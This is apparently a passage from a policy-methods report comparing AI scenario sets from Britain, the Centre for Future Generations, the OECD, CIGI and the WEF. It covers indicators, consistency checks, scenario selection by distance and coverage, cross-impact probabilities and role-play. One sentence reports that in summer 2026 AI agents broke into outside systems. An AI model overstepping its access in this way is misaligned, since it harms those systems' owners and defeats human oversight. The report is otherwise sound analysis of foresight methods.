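The compute indicator separates the scenarios poorly at first. Without the gradual slowdowns that the centre adds, the largest run of 2026 would use about 2.9 × 10²⁷ operations in Plateau and 5.6 × 10²⁷ in Take-off. Outsiders have to estimate this figure, which includes models that companies use only internally, so they could easily miss a twofold difference. The centre's background paper also gives the growth rate since 2010 as four to five times a year. If that trend continued, the largest run of 2026 would use at least 7.4 × 10²⁷ operations, more than in any of the five scenarios.

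RE-Bench works better in principle. After two years, the slow scenarios would score between 0.85 and 0.95 and the fast ones between 1.15 and 1.25, so a single test could tell them apart. However, the centre's estimate for Take-off at the end of 2025 was already 1.21, which implies a rise about twice as large as its own yearly steps allow. The centre also expects scores to stop being informative before about 1.7, and even a higher score would not show whether research had become three times as fast.

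The same indicator reading can have several causes. In the centre's Plateau scenario, training runs grow slowly because money and data run short, while in Diplomacy their growth slows after a major accident. An official who watched only the size of training runs could mistake one scenario for the other. The indicators also miss any driver that isn't on the list, because nobody chooses a measure for it.

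None of the AI scenario sets examined so far is updated continuously, although cross-impact tables and language models could make revisions very fast. The people who use scenarios work more slowly. The health department, for example, transcribed, coded and analysed the interviews in which it tested its adapted scenarios. If the scenarios had changed every month, the later interviews would have tested different scenarios from the earlier ones. Hurried changes also get less scrutiny, as the centre found with its late additions on DeepSeek.

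Continuous updating suits the facts in a scenario set better than its structure. A small team could keep a public list of each variable's current state, with the date and the evidence, and a second list of important events that no variable captures. Users could see from changes to the first list which scenarios to set aside for now, and an entry on the second would bring the next edition forward. Under this rule, the pauses of 2026 would have triggered an early revision of the British set, but the November summit would not have, because its results fit under global cooperation. The Straits Times reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but only a binding agreement that included many more countries would change the centre's answer.

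## What the cases share and where they differ

Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) developed the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* for a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held with the Canadian government in March 2025. They crossed five rates of progress with two levels of human control over AI and three sizes of the leading group of developers. This gave 30 configurations, few enough to fit on one page, from which they chose five scenarios.

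| Set | Variables | Configurations | Grounds for exclusion | Who judged | Written up | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues, 2022 | 14, with 3 or 4 states | 15,116,544 | duplicates; apparently no check of compatibility | survey respondents rated single states | 4 | scores for states |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | 5, with 2 states | 32 | implausible or incoherent | over 70 experts | 5 | none |
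| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 6, with 5 levels | 15,625 | none published | officials and outside experts | 5 | none |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | 9, with 2 states | 512 | inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant | the centre's staff | 10 endings | none |
| OECD, 2026 | 1, with 4 states | 4 | none needed | the OECD's authors, with expert advice | 4 | none |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026 | 3, with 2 to 5 states | 30 | no check; chosen for relevance | the authors | 5 | remarks in words |

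Every set has a variable for how capable AI becomes. All except the OECD's also cover who has the best systems and whether people can control them. The British sets, the Centre for Future Generations' and Kilian's include rivalry or cooperation between countries as a variable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention geopolitics only as something readers may want to add. Only the British sets score adoption, and only the 2026 edition scores job losses separately. Only Kilian and his colleagues asked when high-level AI would arrive and in which part of the world.

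The recurrence of capability, access, control and rivalry is weaker evidence of their importance than it seems, because the analysts read one another's work. The Centre for Future Generations took part in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group whose members criticised each other's drafts. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both the centre's scenarios and the OECD's.

The sets also divide these subjects differently. The British access score combines the number of leading developers and the strength of open-weight models on a single scale, with a few dominant companies and weak open models at the low end. A world with many frontier developers and weak open models has no obvious place on that scale. The small AI example treats the two as separate variables, and eight of its 24 surviving configurations describe such a world. Merging two variables can therefore exclude futures, as a consistency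 check does, but without anyone having to give a reason for the exclusion.

### How much the checks remove

| Set | All configurations | After the check | Written up | Reduction by the check | Reduction by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI scenarios, 2023 | 32 | 13 | 5 | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Centre for Future Generations | 512 | 210 | 10 | 2.4-fold | 21-fold |
| Norwegian defence study | 768 | 12 | 6 | 64-fold | 2-fold |
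| Human technology in 1,000 years | 5,760 | 16 | 10 | 360-fold | 1.6-fold |

In both AI sets, the check removed more than half of the field, but selection then narrowed it at least as much. The other two studies relied far more on their checks, although a strict scoring threshold explains part of the reduction in the last row. Norwegian planners knew a good deal about who could invade Norway, but AI analysts can rule out few combinations with the same confidence. Their final sets therefore depend mainly on what they find interesting or useful.

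Those reasons are usually harder to trace than the exclusions. The British experts voted, and the Centre for Future Generations settled on "must-have" futures in internal discussion. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain their choices more openly. They favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them, and left out AI of roughly human ability because they expect superintelligence to follow almost at once. Although they consider superintelligence under human control highly unlikely, they included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

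For weaker AI, Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept only the controllable versions, because they reasoned that such systems should be easier to control and that people will use them more. That choice looks doubtful after the summer of 2026, when agents well short of superintelligence broke into outside systems. But a reader can find the choice and restore the missing futures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota could also have judged each of the 30 configurations as a whole, which would have taken 30 judgements instead of the 31 needed to check the pairs.

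### Choosing for distance and coverage

Analysts can make selection more systematic by measuring how different two configurations are. The simplest measure counts the variables in which they differ:

d(x, y) = number of variables whose states differ between x and y

A diverse set of scenarios is one whose two most similar members are as far apart as possible. Coverage is a separate aim, measured by how many of the states, or permitted pairs of states, appear in the set. A set is relevant to policy if its scenarios would change a decision.

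The 24 configurations of the AI example form 2,024 possible sets of three. Two configurations can be as far as 4 apart, but three can't all be that far from each other, because at least two must have the same number of developers ("few" or "many"). In the most spread-out sets, the closest two configurations are 3 apart.

| Requirement added | Sets of three left |
|---|---|
| none | 2,024 |
| any two futures differ in at least three variables | 72 |
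| every state appears at least once | 24 |
| one future combines "accelerates" with "none" | 12 |
| no future combines "slows", "many" and "wide", which are hard to reconcile | 8 |
| the accelerating future has few developers | 2 |

The distance and coverage requirements leave 24 sets. The other requirements, which are judgements about plausibility and policy, narrow these to two, which differ only in whether the binding agreement is paired with slow or continued progress. Continued progress is the harder test of an agreement because countries still have much to gain by breaking it. Choosing the set with continued progress gives the first three rows below.

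| | Pace | Developers | Gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | slows | many | narrow | partial |
| B | continues | many | wide | binding |
| C | accelerates | few | wide | none |
| D (optional) | accelerates | many | narrow | none |

Futures A to C include every state but only 18 of the 35 permitted pairs. One missing pair is "accelerates" with "narrow", a world in which anyone can download rapidly improving AI. The British set of 2026 has a similar omission. Adding D to A to C includes this pair and raises coverage to 22 pairs, but D differs from both A and C in only two variables. Any set of four has this limitation, because the exclusions allow only three combinations of developers and gap. At least two of the four futures must therefore share a combination, and those two can differ only in the other two variables. Covering all 35 pairs takes eight futures, because pace and agreement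 have eight permitted pairings and each future contains one.

Counting differences treats them all as equally important. It also misses any difference the variables don't capture, so the Centre for Future Generations' two endings to its arms race would count as the same future. If analysts instead count steps along a scale, so that "slows" is further from "accelerates" than from "continues", they will tend to pick extremes and neglect the middle.

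A planner with a particular policy can avoid some of this by testing the policy against every configuration before choosing which futures to study. Suppose a ministry's plan depends on open-weight models staying close to the frontier. The plan fails in all 16 configurations where the gap between them is wide and may work in the other eight. The ministry can then pick futures from both groups, and it will learn more from these than from three futures in which the plan fails for the same reason.

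### Scenarios that overlap

Configurations are mutually exclusive because each variable has one state at a time. The Government Office for Science describes its five scenarios as "not mutually exclusive" because it expects the real future to contain elements of each, or to move from one to another. These statements are compatible because the scenarios are only five of the 15,625 possible combinations of scores. The world will almost certainly be in one of the other combinations, and may pass through several by 2030.

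This makes it risky to ask which scenario the world is in. Imagine that by 2030 AI is extremely powerful and anyone can download it, but few people use it. On the British scales, that world might score 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for everything else. Adding up the differences in scores shows how far this world is from each scenario.

| Scenario | Total difference | Its capability score |
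|---|---|---|
| Open Frontier | 6 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 10 | 5 |
| Slow Burn | 11 | 1 |
| Augmented Growth | 12 | 3 |
| Transformation Economy | 14 | 3 |

The closest match is Open Frontier, a future in which AI progress has slowed. An official who reported only that name would be nearly right on five variables but as wrong as the scale allows on the most important one. Reporting the state of each variable avoids this problem. *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, a call for participants in a morphological study with 13 variables and 43 states, similarly planned to derive indicators from each state rather than from each finished scenario.

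Even mutually exclusive states may be hard to tell apart while they are happening. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat a plateau and continued fast progress as nearly interchangeable, because people living through a plateau could not be sure that a breakthrough wouldn't end it the next month. The difference is clear in hindsight, but governments have to act before then, so they would do better to treat a plateau as a judgment they may have to reverse than as a path the world has taken.

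### The dispute over likelihoods

The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations both decline to give probabilities for their scenarios. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside its scope and argues that more data or calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The Centre for Future Generations wanted readers to consider every future. Overlapping scenarios also can't have probabilities that add up to 100 percent, but this is not the main reason for leaving them out.

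Both nevertheless removed combinations they considered implausible, which requires a rough judgement of likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also rely on probability when they argue that governments should prepare for human-level AI or superintelligence within five years even if the chance were only 5 percent, because the consequences would be so large. The argument is reasonable, but it would be much weaker if the chance were one in a million, so it needs at least a lower limit on the probability.

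Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, show how to calculate such numbers. Experts estimate the probability of each state alone, then judge how much more or less likely one state becomes if another is known to occur. This ratio is the cross-impact multiplier:

C = P(a given b) ÷ P(a), so P(a and b) = C × P(a) × P(b)

If accelerating progress had a probability of 30 percent and a binding agreement 10 percent, a multiplier of ½ would give them a joint probability of 1.5 percent. If the two were unrelated, the multiplier would be 1 and the joint probability 3 percent. Excluding the pair, as the AI example does, amounts to a multiplier of zero. The multiplier does not indicate whether one development causes the other. It is the same in both directions, so experts need to make only half as many judgements as in cross-impact balance.

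Roponen and Salo applied the method to 3D printing in the Finnish armed forces up to 2035. Their 11 variables, with three states each, gave 177,147 possible configurations. Military and civilian specialists discussed the states in a four-hour online workshop and assigned each a probability. They scored the influences between variables from −3 to 3, and the researchers converted these scores to multipliers between ⅓ and 3. They skipped pairs of variables that were independent of each other once other variables were known.

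Some of the experts' answers were impossible. In one row, stable industry growth raised the probability of some ranges of printing costs and lowered none, but the probabilities of all the ranges must add up to 100 percent. The program therefore searches for probabilities that fit the experts' judgements as closely as possible. It adds one variable at a time and keeps the original probability of each state. The calculation took 3.9 seconds on a laptop.

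The armed forces could act on the results. Printed spare parts had a 41 percent chance of playing no great role in either peace or crisis. An important role was practically impossible if the forces had little access to digital models of the parts. Collecting the models and setting up ways to order and use printed parts takes a lot of time and effort, so Roponen and Salo advised starting as soon as possible if the forces wanted that option.

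The study also shows why a single detailed scenario should rarely get a high probability, since added details can't make a scenario more likely even when they make it more convincing. Seven of the variables described conditions outside the armed forces, and the most probable of their 2,187 combinations had a probability of only 8.62 percent.

The precision of such figures is partly artificial. Eleven three-state variables have at most 495 multipliers, far too few to determine 177,147 probabilities. Many distributions therefore fit the same judgements, and the program's choice depends on its starting point, which Roponen and Salo set to favour an even spread. They show how to find the highest probability that the judgements allow for any scenario. The lowest can be found in the same way, and publishing both would show readers how tightly the experts' judgements constrain each scenario's probability.

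Roponen and Salo also discuss seven objections that James Derbyshire raised to probabilities in futures work, and claim to answer three of them in part. One is that analysts must list every possible outcome before they can assign probabilities. The Finnish method lets analysts add or split states later without discarding earlier estimates. That helps once somebody has noticed a missing outcome, but it would not have helped the British office see in June 2026 that it should set aside some probability for pauses by AI laboratories. Roponen and Salo concede that computation cannot resolve other objections, such as changing relationships and the subjectivity of the estimates, though careful questioning of experts may help.

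For AI, probabilities seem most defensible when they cover one variable at a stated date, as in the appliedAI Institute's 5 percent for a plateau within 36 months. Planners often need to know only whether a probability is above some threshold. If a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent a £100 million loss in one group of futures, it pays for itself on average when those futures have a combined probability above 10 percent. Experts who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 10 percent.

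### A two-axis set for comparison

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses a simpler method. It combines two rates of AI progress (exponential or incremental) with two levels of worker readiness (widespread or limited) and describes the four resulting scenarios for 2030.

| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
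| Incremental progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

The set covers its whole field, so nobody had to exclude or select anything. Unlike the six AI sets, it includes workforce skills as a variable, which makes the difference between adaptation and mass unemployment easy to see. For a company planning its training budget, it may be a better choice than a set with nine variables about superpowers and model weights.

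The drawback is that other conditions enter the stories without being compared systematically. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI cheap, and regulation lags. In The Age of Displacement, some governments try to restrict mass deployment, but competition makes the restrictions untenable. The set therefore has no scenario that combines rapid progress with effective regulation, although the axes allow one. A consistency check might also have raised doubts about Supercharged Progress, which requires a radical redesign of education to prepare workers widely within about four years.

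The World Economic Forum gives starting values for most of its indicators, including unemployment (5 percent) and the share of businesses scaling up AI agents (23 percent), but for each future it shows only the direction of change, without thresholds. Its measure of AI capability is a test on which the five best models already averaged 84.2 out of 100, which leaves little room to distinguish exponential from incremental progress.

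### Role-play

In a role-play, participants act as governments, companies or other parties and respond to each other's moves. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys methods ranging from novels to expert surveys and concludes that realistic role-plays, built on data and open to both experts and the public, get too little attention. Avin has worked on such exercises himself, so he has an interest in this conclusion, and his chapter led to a role-play called Intelligence Rising. He acknowledges that gaps in participants' knowledge can derail a session, and that much depends on the available expertise and facilitation.

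Role-play adds the sequence of actions that a configuration lacks. A group could begin with future B, in which a binding agreement holds while progress continues, and give each player reasons to cheat. If the agreement collapses within an hour in every session, the group should reconsider its judgement that the two states can coexist. The players' behaviour isn't proof, since officials playing China may act quite differently from the Chinese government. Each session also follows only one path, so role-play works well for examining three or four configurations but poorly for surveying all 24.

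### Testing whether scenarios improve decisions

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials find the scenarios helpful, but people can enjoy a workshop and leave with the same plan, or with unjustified confidence in a new one. The Finnish case study demonstrates a calculation, and Avin's survey assesses the strengths and limits of each method. Neither compares the decisions of people who used scenarios with those of people who didn't.

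A controlled trial could compare the methods by randomly assigning policy teams to use a morphological set, a two-axis grid, or no scenarios. All three groups would receive the same background evidence, because otherwise any improvement might come from the evidence rather than the scenarios. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used could rate how well its plan coped with a surprise that appeared in none of the materials. The teams could also forecast events due within a few months, so that the organisers could check whether the scenarios had made them better calibrated or only more imaginative.
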